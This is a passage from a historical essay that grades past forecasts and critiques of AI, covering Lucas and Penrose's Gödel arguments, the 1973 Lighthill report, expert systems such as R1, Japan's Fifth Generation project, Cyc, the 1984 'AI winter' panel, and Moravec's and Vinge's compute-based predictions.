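Other critics tried to prove a limit with mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For each such system he constructed a sentence, G, which amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system proved G, G would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

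Two critics used the theorem to argue against thinking machines in 1961. Mortimer Taube argued that mathematics needs intuition that no formal procedure can replace. The philosopher John Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system and has its own sentence G, which it cannot prove but a person can see to be true. He concluded that no machine can equal a human mind.

The standard reply is that people can see that G is true only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for a program complicated enough to match a human mind. People can establish that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, but the system can usually prove this too. Armstrong and colleagues also found that Lucas had assumed, without saying so, that a real program instantly knows everything that follows from its rules. Actual programs, like people, make mistakes and overlook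 consequences.

Lucas's argument sets no limit on how well a machine can perform, so it is hard to test. The closest to a forecast that Armstrong and colleagues could find in it was that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. There is little sign of this so far. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar guided a computer through a complete, formally checked proof of Gödel's theorem itself, and by 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems.

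The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and extended it in 1994. He proposed that human understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. This is a prediction about physics, and nobody has found such a process. Penrose also printed a chess position in which White, though far behind in pieces, could draw easily by keeping a wall of pawns closed. Deep Thought, the strongest program of its day, opened the wall to capture a rook and lost. The blunder showed a weakness in how that program judged positions and had nothing to do with Gödel's theorem.

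## The Lighthill report of 1973

James Lighthill, a British mathematician, made some of the same criticisms as Dreyfus, but he made them as an adviser to people who controlled research budgets. The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of scientific research at British universities, and more and more AI researchers were applying to it. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's view of the field and approached Lighthill in September 1971.

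Lighthill was a Cambridge professor famous for his work on fluid flow. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with four replies. An online edition is titled *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

### Thirty-nine days

Lighthill called the survey a "highly personal view" of how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading, conversations and letters. He listed about fifty people whose writings or comments he had used. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar cites an estimate of expenses for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

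Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained in his reply that Lighthill had read the leading Americans on the list, including McCarthy and Minsky, but had not asked for their opinions. He also wondered why Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot experiments.

Agar uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, so the survey was less independent than it appeared. Agar traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed an important paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. This principle was likely to make him hard on research into intelligence in general. A contributor to *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, however, defended Lighthill's appointment as normal British practice and called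 him "very much an inside-outsider".

### Automation, the nervous system and the bridge

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Advanced automation aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, assembling products and proving theorems. Computer-based research on the central nervous system used programs to model how brains and minds work. He thought that both had clear aims, and that automation belonged with engineering and the models with psychology and biology.

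The remaining category was a "bridge" between these two, and Lighthill called its main activity "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included chess programs as well as machines with cameras and arms. He saw no reason to treat AI as a single field unless the bridge supplied ideas to the other two categories.

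Lighthill also mentioned a theory that men build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, though he called it highly uncertain. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

### The verdict and the forecasts behind it

Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised" when researchers entered it around 1950 and 1960. He found some respectable results in automation and models of the nervous system, but fewer than researchers had hoped. Programs could recognise speech only with a very small vocabulary, and machine translation had cost enormous sums for little useful result, as the ALPAC committee had found in 1966. The best chess programs played about as well as members of an English county club.

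Lighthill was most critical of robots. They needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes, and researchers had found it extremely difficult to coordinate a mechanical eye and hand even as well as an octopus can.

Lighthill wrote that "inflated predictions" had failed, but did not quote any from the 1950s or 1960s. He did quote letters he received in 1972 from unnamed "able and respected scientists". They wrote of a possible "all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base" in the 1980s and of "machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by the year 2000". Lighthill advised his readers to compare past predictions with results before believing new ones. This was good advice, since neither possibility came about on time.

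### Why searching was not enough

Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. After four moves, two by each side, there are 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. After eight moves there are 35⁸, or about 2 trillion. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would take 1.5 seconds to search four moves ahead and 26 days to search eight. Even a computer 35 times as fast could look only one move further ahead in the same time, which is why Lighthill thought that faster machines would not solve the problem.

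He saw the same difficulty in any program with a large store of knowledge. A thousand facts can be combined into about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and a program cannot try them all to find which belong together.

Lighthill believed that programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion only by using detailed human knowledge of the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of a molecule from the masses of its fragments. Its designers had studied how molecules break up, so the program could rule out most structures without trying them. General problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on actual problems. He drew a similar lesson from chess, where people had supplied the rules for judging a position and the computer mainly added speed.

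The argument is strong against blind search but goes too far in allowing only one remedy. Michie's reply mentions alpha-beta pruning, a general method for games such as chess. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. In the best case, it examines only about 3 million of the 2 trillion sequences. Coming near that requires looking at good moves first, which takes some knowledge of chess, but the method itself contains none. Pruning roughly doubles how far ahead a program can look, though the number of sequences still grows exponentially.

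The strongest challenge to Lighthill's argument was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which some researchers thought had revived the case for AI as a single field. It could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in typed English, follow instructions to stack them and query ambiguous ones. Lighthill admired the work, but pointed out that even this tiny world needed a large computer and that the conversation was slow. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working on a much wider range of subjects. Researchers never extended them to ordinary conversation, and the programs that could eventually hold one had learned from text.

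### Four replies and a review

In the replies by Sutherland and colleagues, two writers largely supported Lighthill and two opposed him. Sutherland argued that "B" should stand for basic research, with its own clear aim of finding the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not a brain or a factory uses them. He objected that the definition was so loose that Lighthill might be crediting B's successes to research on the nervous system. He had a good case, since Lighthill described Winograd's program as a robot but said it contributed mainly to the study of human language.

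Sutherland also denied that the explosion proved anything about the future. Researchers had known about it for years and were studying rules of thumb to deal with it. He wrote that nobody could yet know how far such rules would work with very large stores of knowledge.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, agreed with Lighthill's conclusions. Defenders of basic AI research credited it with useful programming techniques, but Needham replied that several of these were older or came from elsewhere. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities, and that it would be equally disastrous to reject them all or to give them all privileged access to money.

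Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a former chemist who worked at Edinburgh, valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought. He proposed the name "cognitive science" for such work. He disagreed with Lighthill only about the brain's anatomy, because he expected more from programs that modelled abilities such as language than from models of nerve cells.

Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and those theories, not the tunnels, connect aircraft design with the study of bird flight. He argued that robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence. He admitted that the theory was still primitive.

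McCarthy answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). Like Sutherland, he thought Lighthill had missed the field's main purpose, which in his view was to study the structure of information and of problem solving, independently of brains and applications. He also disputed Lighthill's comparison of AI with an automatic landing system that used conventional engineering and performed better than human pilots. McCarthy agreed that AI was unnecessary on a clear runway with radio signals, but not on an unmarked dirt strip that "might have cows or potholes or muddy places on it".

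On chess, McCarthy wrote that experiments had already contradicted Lighthill, because programs usually went wrong by failing to examine the right line of play rather than by misjudging the final position. He added that he would lose his £250 bet with David Levy if programs did not improve enough by 1978, and he did lose it.

### The debate at the Royal Institution

The BBC filmed Lighthill debating with Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had left Edinburgh in 1970. The University of Edinburgh's page *BBC TV* (2017) dates the debate to June 1973. The motion was that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. According to the programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, Lighthill was very pessimistic about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence.

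That is close to a limit claim, and it goes further than his survey, where he called any speculation beyond the end of the century too uncertain to mention.

McCarthy's notes for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), set out what he planned to say, which may differ from what he said. He wanted to show that there were real questions about the mechanisms of thought that experiments could answer. He called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple case that is easy to study, and planned to ask whether Lighthill would "advocate doing genetics on elephants". In reply to the theory about childbirth, he planned to say that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist analyse AI.

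One of his points was that human-level machines might take a long time, so 25 years was too early to declare failure. This is a good argument against the claim that there is a limit to what machines can do, but it is not a defence of the researchers who had promised quick results.

### Grading Lighthill

Lighthill's verdict on the past was mostly accurate. Simon and Newell's deadlines had passed, machine translation was poor, and even McCarthy and Sutherland did not claim that the early promises had come true. His low opinion of basic research was less fair because, as he acknowledged, that research had also produced programming languages that people used well beyond AI.

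His forecast covered the next 25 years, to 1997:

| Forecast | Result by 1997 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots would keep disappointing | Industrial robots were common, but none could do varied work in ordinary surroundings | Right |
| No general system would learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century | None existed; large language models came about twenty years later | Right |
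| Progress would be fastest in work on particular practical problems | Programs read cheques, took dictation and scheduled deliveries | Right |
| AI would break up into separate fields | Speech, vision and robotics had their own conferences, but AI kept its journals and university departments | Partly right |

Lighthill attributed the statement about general systems to people who had studied the work, but he clearly shared their view. In 1986, as Agar notes, he gave an interview titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast", and there was some justification for that claim.

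However, he was wrong about how the practical successes would come about. In 1972 he thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", and that a speech program could learn from examples only if its vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits. By 1997 dictation software could recognise tens of thousands of words. It used general statistical methods that learned from many hours of recorded speech, rather than detailed knowledge of every word written down by its designers. The neural networks that read handwritten digits on cheques also learned from examples.

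After 2012, neural networks spread to vision, speech and translation, which brought these fields closer together again. Lighthill's forecast only ran to 1997, so this does not make it wrong, but it does count against his reason for expecting AI to break up. He had assumed that success would always depend on knowledge specific to each problem, but a general learning method was later able to acquire much of that knowledge itself.

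### The British cuts

The Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell calls the report's impact "seismic" in *Brain boxes* (2025) and writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result. The introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence among British academics and at the SRC that lasted almost a decade.

The report was probably not the only cause. Bushell writes that the council was worried about poor results before it commissioned Lighthill, and it seems to have worried about the cost too. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers. At Edinburgh, Gregory's departure also left nobody to do much of the department's administration, its members competed for computer time, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group elsewhere. Even Sutherland, who defended basic AI research, wrote that there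 was little first-class work of this kind in Britain and that much of it was seven years behind the Americans.

American researchers took the threat seriously. Agar lists a letter to Flowers from Nils Nilsson and ten others in May 1973, and another from Charles Rosen in June. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by allowing the university to reorganise it, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was not an impartial judge, but AI work at Edinburgh did continue. In 1977 researchers there produced an influential compiler for Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

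The report most likely gave the council a respectable reason for cuts it was already inclined to make. Measuring the report's own effect would require comparing the SRC's spending on AI before and after 1973 with its spending on other subjects in the same years.

Lighthill had also predicted that the bridge category would lose prestige and then funding. He helped bring this about in Britain, so the cuts there are poor evidence of foresight. The rest of his forecast had a fairer test in the United States, where Michie estimated that the research effort was at least twenty times as large as Britain's.

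### Criticism from inside the field

Some AI researchers were also unhappy with the field's progress, though for other reasons. In his review, McCarthy judged AI "only moderately successful", with slower solid progress than many physical sciences but perhaps faster than most social sciences. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what it reveals about intelligence. He thought the field lacked theory rather than working programs.

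Drew McDermott had helped design Conniver, a programming language that Sutherland had cited as evidence of rapid progress. In 1976 he published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", an article about how researchers misled themselves. Among other things, he criticized the "wishful mnemonic", a flattering name for part of a program. A programmer who calls a procedure "understand" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name instead and checking whether anyone could still see what it was supposed to achieve. He thought the name of Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver had caused needless excitement.

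He also criticised colleagues who described a program they had only partly written and left later researchers to discover that the rest was difficult. He wanted them to publish careful accounts of their failures. He complained that researchers could not tell how much progress the field had made, but he did not claim that it had reached a limit.

In 1982 Minsky told the journal *Science* that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. He thought programs lacked common sense. A 1961 program could solve university-level calculus problems, but programs twenty years later still lacked much of what a small child knows about everyday objects. McCarthy also considered common sense the central problem, but wanted to express it in formal logic, which Minsky thought was the wrong tool. Minsky still believed that machines would think one day. In 1967, half a generation earlier, he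 had been convinced that most of the problem would be solved within a generation.

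## The Fifth Generation project, Cyc and the expert systems boom

By 1982, when Minsky complained that programs lacked common sense, some companies had begun to save money with expert systems, which worked without it. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow field, much as Lighthill had recommended. Their success encouraged two larger projects, Japan's Fifth Generation and the American Cyc, whose leaders set far more ambitious goals for the next ten years.

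### One rule from R1

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the rules and the facts of the case, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them. *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, 1986) lists three more parts: a user interface, a component that explains how the system reached its conclusion, and a module for entering the experts' knowledge.

The most famous commercial example came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical order for one of its VAX computers contained about 90 components, and customers often left out something necessary or chose parts that did not work together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program to check and complete the orders and to draw a plan for assembling each machine. He called it R1, and DEC called it XCON. (Drew McDermott, who criticised wishful names for programs, was a different person.)

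*R1* (John McDermott, 1980) includes English translations of two of the system's 772 rules. Slightly simplified, one rule is that if a disk drive with two ports is unconnected and two controllers of the right type have nothing attached, R1 should assign the drive to both controllers and record that each supports one device. When these conditions hold, R1 makes the connection and adds the new facts to its memory. Those facts may satisfy the conditions of another rule, and the process continues until the plan is complete.

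On average, three rules could follow any one rule, and a typical order took about 800 steps. Trying every sequence would mean checking 3⁸⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 382 digits. R1 avoided this combinatorial explosion because the conditions in its rules were nearly always enough to pick an acceptable next step. It had to try alternatives only when arranging certain modules in sequence.

Late in 1979, six experts checked R1's plans for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes in its knowledge. McDermott's team corrected the rules, and R1 then configured all the orders correctly. This second result is weak evidence because the same orders had revealed the mistakes. Long use was a better test, and by 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

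### What R1 saved and what it cost

Muehlhauser quotes a textbook estimate that R1 was saving DEC $40 million a year by 1986. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and the Middlesex page put the saving at $25 million. The figures probably came from the company and would have been hard for outsiders to check, but even $25 million would have paid for a large team of programmers.

Other companies had good reason to be interested in expert systems, though R1's savings were not typical. The same textbook reports that the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems, which together saved about $10 million a year. That is about $100,000 per system, and R1 saved at least 250 times as much. Even so, nearly every large American company had an AI group by the late 1980s, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

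Expert systems also needed constant upkeep. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a DEC employee, describes how R1 grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to 2,500 about four years later, as DEC corrected its knowledge and added new products. The company's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and he warned other companies against inflated expectations.

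### Japan's ten-year targets

In October 1981 the Japanese government presented its plan for a fifth generation of computers, to follow the four built from valves, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected industry to match this, according to Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) in *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their 1983 book. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, started with about forty researchers and insisted that all be under 35.

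The plan's most exact target was for speed. The new machines were to perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, each roughly one step of if-then reasoning. Computers of the time managed about 10,000 to 100,000. The planners also wanted a system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would do 90 per cent of the work of translating between Japanese and English, leaving the rest to people. The computers were also to converse in ordinary language and understand speech and pictures, but the planners gave no comparable measure of success for conversation.

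Edward Feigenbaum, who led a pioneering expert systems group at Stanford, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made bolder forecasts based on this plan. They predicted machines that would learn, draw inferences, make decisions and otherwise behave in ways people had considered "the exclusive province of human reason". They expected the productivity of professionals and clerks to rise by orders of magnitude. They argued that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. Feigenbaum was an expert on the technology, but he had also helped to found companies that sold it and wanted the United States to start a similar programme.

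In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, published in *Reason* in 1983, McCarthy disagreed about the timetable. He had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logical inference, since he considered this straightforward engineering. But he thought common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He also doubted that engineers borrowed from computer companies for three years were the right people for the problem.

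### What ICOT delivered by 1992

ICOT spent more than $400 million and built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors. It measured roughly 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of its target. It also produced an operating system, a language for parallel logic programming, and experimental programs for legal reasoning and protein analysis. It produced neither a computer that could hold a conversation nor a translator that met the 1981 specification.

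In 1993 an American panel led by Feigenbaum himself concluded that ICOT had succeeded in parallel computing but done little to advance AI. ICOT had dropped its goals for language or passed them to a separate project on electronic dictionaries. Few customers wanted ICOT's special machines, because ordinary workstations were improving quickly and cost much less. After 1992 ICOT's researchers adapted their software to run on ordinary computers.

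Defenders of the project valued it for training young computer scientists and complained that outsiders had exaggerated its aims. That complaint is only partly fair, because although Feigenbaum and McCorduck added forecasts of their own, they also quoted the Japanese planners on "the approaching realization of automatic interpretation and translation". The project met its target for speed, the part McCarthy had expected to succeed, but missed its targets for language. The forecast of Japanese dominance also failed.

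### Cyc and learning by reading

Fear of Japanese competition also helped to start Cyc. American computer companies set up a joint research centre, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in Austin, Texas, and Douglas Lenat began the project there in 1984. He wanted to fix a weakness of expert systems, which could fail absurdly outside their own field. In one of his examples, a program for diagnosing skin diseases is given a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles.

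Lenat's remedy was to enter by hand the knowledge that people rarely write down, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. He expected this knowledge to let Cyc understand ordinary texts. For example, someone who reads that Napoleon died in 1821 and that Wellington was saddened can infer that Wellington was still alive, because they know that the dead have no feelings. With enough such knowledge, Lenat thought, Cyc would understand texts well enough to learn from them, and people would no longer have to enter most facts themselves.

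The forecast behind Cyc was that people would enter knowledge by hand until the program could learn by reading. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the work would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He planned for the project to take ten years, and in 1991 he and Feigenbaum still expected the switch to reading in the mid-1990s.

The change did not come, and people still did much of the work of extending Cyc when Lenat died in 2023. By the late 2010s its builders had spent over 1,000 person-years on it, about three times his estimate. Cyc then contained more than 24 million rules and facts, but this total cannot be compared directly with Lenat's 250,000, because a simple fact takes less effort to enter than a general rule. His company had found paying customers, so the program was useful, though not in the way he had forecast.

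Lenat's forecast did not come true by the date he gave, but the idea behind it is harder to refute, because his supporters can always answer that Cyc still needs more facts. Large language models are better evidence against the idea. They acquired a great deal of common knowledge from text without starting from a hand-built store of facts. Lenat, like Bar-Hillel, had wrongly assumed that people would have to write this knowledge down for the machine. In the last year of his life, Lenat argued that Cyc's explicit reasoning could help correct language models' false statements, which is a separate claim from his 1980s forecast.

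### Narrow programs or human-level AI?

Muehlhauser argues that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow expert systems. His best evidence comes from the business press. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but then described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later, the same writer expected expert systems to outperform people only in tasks that were "very specialized and very few". Muehlhauser also knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computer power and had little to do with expert systems.

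Several AI scientists made cautious forecasts at the time. The British researcher Margaret Boden wrote one for a meeting near Vienna in August 1983, published in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983). She expected expert systems to multiply enormously within ten years but to remain narrow. She thought adding rules would improve them only until the interactions between rules became too hard to control. She did not expect researchers to solve the deep problems of large knowledge bases within the decade, and she considered open-ended learning especially difficult.

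All of this held up well to 1993. Boden's forecast for employment was less accurate. She expected AI and related technology to destroy many factory and clerical jobs. Many British factory jobs did disappear over those ten years, but AI had little to do with it.

Muehlhauser's claim fits what companies were buying, but it leaves out much of what the leaders of the two largest projects hoped for. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote about machines that would take over abilities previously reserved for people, and The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* told readers in 1983 to expect computers "capable of intelligent reasoning" in ten years. Lenat wanted a program that could learn about any subject. None of them promised human-level AI by a certain date, so Muehlhauser is strictly right. But their forecasts were still of broad intelligence, and they failed for much the same reason as the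 earlier ones.

Some customers also expected more than the scientists did. Roger Schank of Yale told of a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies. The developer believed that an expert system contained everything a specialist knew and behaved just like the specialist. When Schank objected that nobody knew how to build that, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

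### The "AI winter" panel of 1984

Schank told this story in Austin in 1984, during a panel discussion at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Drew McDermott, who chaired it, described a worst case in which, five years later, AI had lost its funding and its reputation. He said some people already called this an "AI winter", a period in which disappointment reduces funding for AI and interest in it.

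McDermott said he did not think his scenario was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public so that it would not happen. Even so, people often remember the discussion as a prediction of the collapse that followed.

Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups whose staff had little training beyond reading a book, and he expected these groups to disappoint their employers. Company heads would then complain to senior Pentagon officials, who controlled much of the research money. He also admitted that he might not manage in fifty years what he had once hoped to do in ten.

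Ron Ohlander managed AI research at the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA. He expected many projects to fail and some makers of computers and expert systems to go out of business, but thought enough projects would succeed to keep government money flowing. John McDermott, the designer of R1, thought customers disappointed by a program would adjust their expectations and keep using it rather than turn against AI. When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than R1, McDermott named several, but he could not say how much companies other than DEC used theirs or what they saved.

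Most of the worst case did not happen in full by 1989:

| Drew McDermott's worst case | Position by the end of 1989 |
|---|---|
| DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail | Partly true: a test vehicle followed roads, but DARPA had cut its support for AI |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government abandons computing | False: the project was still running, and the government continued to support computing |
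| Every AI start-up fails | False: many failed or shrank, but others survived |
| Large companies lose interest | Partly true: some reduced their AI work, while DEC and others continued |
| Nobody can get money for AI | False: money became scarcer but did not disappear |
| Researchers rename their projects | Partly true: the habit became more common in the 1990s |

A milder version clearly did happen. According to the online article *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines, which were computers built for AI programming, collapsed in 1987, and Strategic Computing stopped new spending on AI in 1988. The article also names Minsky as one of the two people who gave the warning in 1984, but he is not among the speakers in the printed discussion.

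The panel's discussion was a timely warning, but Drew McDermott was wrong to call even a mild AI winter unlikely. Ohlander was right about the business failures but wrong about government money. Schank came closest, although he expected disappointed companies to start the decline. Instead, the makers of Lisp machines failed largely because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs.

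John McDermott was also partly right, because companies kept using rule-based software to check orders, assess loans and calculate taxes, often without calling it AI. One businessman at the panel said that his company had replaced the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and was trying to stop using the term "AI" altogether.

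## Forecasts from computing power: Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI from the 1990s, like the three earlier ones that Muehlhauser found, relied on the growth of computer power. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain, extends the past growth in the speed a given sum buys, and finds the year when that speed reaches the estimate. If a brain's work takes N operations per second, a computer at that price performs C, and speed doubles every T years, the wait is T × log₂(N/C) years.

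Because the date depends on the logarithm of N, even a large error in N shifts it only moderately. An estimate that is a hundred times too low makes the date too early by fewer than seven doublings, which is about seven years if speed doubles every year and thirteen if it doubles every two. A more serious problem is that the method gives a date for hardware, which is a date for intelligence only if the right software arrives at about the same time. Hans Moravec, who did most to develop the method, accepted this condition openly. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines.

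### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec came to this view as a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford in the early 1970s, when he found the laboratory's computer far too slow for even simple vision with two cameras. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and was waiting for conceptual breakthroughs. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain was equivalent to about a trillion operations a second. The computers he could use performed about a million. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he argued that ten years might be enough to close this gap. He later explained that he had been thinking of an effort like the Apollo programme, with a million chips linked together for a few billion dollars. Nobody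 made that effort, so the forecast was never properly tested.

In the 1980s Moravec based a new estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation in its later form:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
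2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

In 1988 Moravec had used neuron count instead of volume for the last step, and his total was ten times lower. *The Universal Robot* expresses that lower total as ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, with one Cray equal to one retina. He switched to volume because brain neurons are much larger than retinal ones and probably do more work each.

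The last step is the weakest. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but a human retina covers about eleven square centimetres. The brain's volume is therefore only a few thousand times the retina's, which would reduce his estimate to a few million MIPS. His own neuron counts, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would reduce it to one million MIPS.

Other methods gave much higher estimates. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, is a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 100 million columns of cells, with 10¹⁴ links between them. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied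 that the result of a computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". He was right in principle, but nobody had programs that did the work of the rest of the brain to compare it with.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs needed about 16,000 instructions per position. By this measure Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded equally plausible, so the agreement is very weak evidence.

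### Moravec's dates and the machines people built

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. The title of one section, "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", implies a date of 2028. Readers disagree about whether he meant intelligent machines or only the hardware for them.

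Both hardware forecasts came true early. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. In November 2020 Microsoft began selling the Xbox Series X, a $499 games console whose graphics processor could perform 12 trillion operations a second.

By December 1997 Moravec had raised his target to 100 trillion operations a second, but he still expected computers to reach it before 2030 because they were improving faster. By his figures, the doubling time had fallen from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, so the target, equal to 100 million MIPS, was 17.6 doublings away. Computers would reach it in 2015 if they doubled in power every year, in 2024 if they did so every 18 months,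 and in 2033 if they did so every two years. Moravec's forecast that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s was sensible given this range.

On a reasonable reading, the forecast for speed has come true. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card that performs about 105 trillion operations a second. It cost $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though the buyer also needed a computer to put it in. The card reaches this speed only on work that can be split into thousands of identical calculations. Ordinary programs, which Moravec's MIPS ratings described, run far more slowly on a home computer. But neural networks consist almost entirely of work that can be split this way, so the card's speed is relevant to AI.

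The Nvidia card has far less memory than Moravec expected. His hardware forecast included one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 million megabytes. The card has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly 3,000 times too little. Closing that gap would take more than eleven doublings, which is very unlikely before 2030.

Moravec also expected supercomputers to pass his target within about ten years. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gives 1.5 trillion operations a second for the fastest machine of December 1997, and IBM's Blue Gene/L exceeded 100 trillion in 2005. But Moravec thought nobody would devote a $20 million computer to imitating one person when millions of inexpensive people were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. By the 2020s, companies were spending far more than $20 million on computing to train a single language model. They could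 justify the cost because they could copy the trained program and sell its services to millions of customers.

Moravec had described this copying himself. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to learn from large sets of examples and then pass the results to many robots. This was one of his best forecasts, but he did not see that it undermined his argument about cost.

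### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, presented his forecast at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." In the main text, he expected that such intelligence would actually be created within that period, and wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

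Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought it would make all existing models of the future useless. Like Good, he expected superhuman machines to design still better ones. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: intelligent computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought improving people with computers would probably be easier than pure AI. In his opinion, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He didn't think the singularity had already happened in 1993, so a high test score is not enough to fulfil his forecast. It also requires the rapid, self-sustaining progress that he considered essential.

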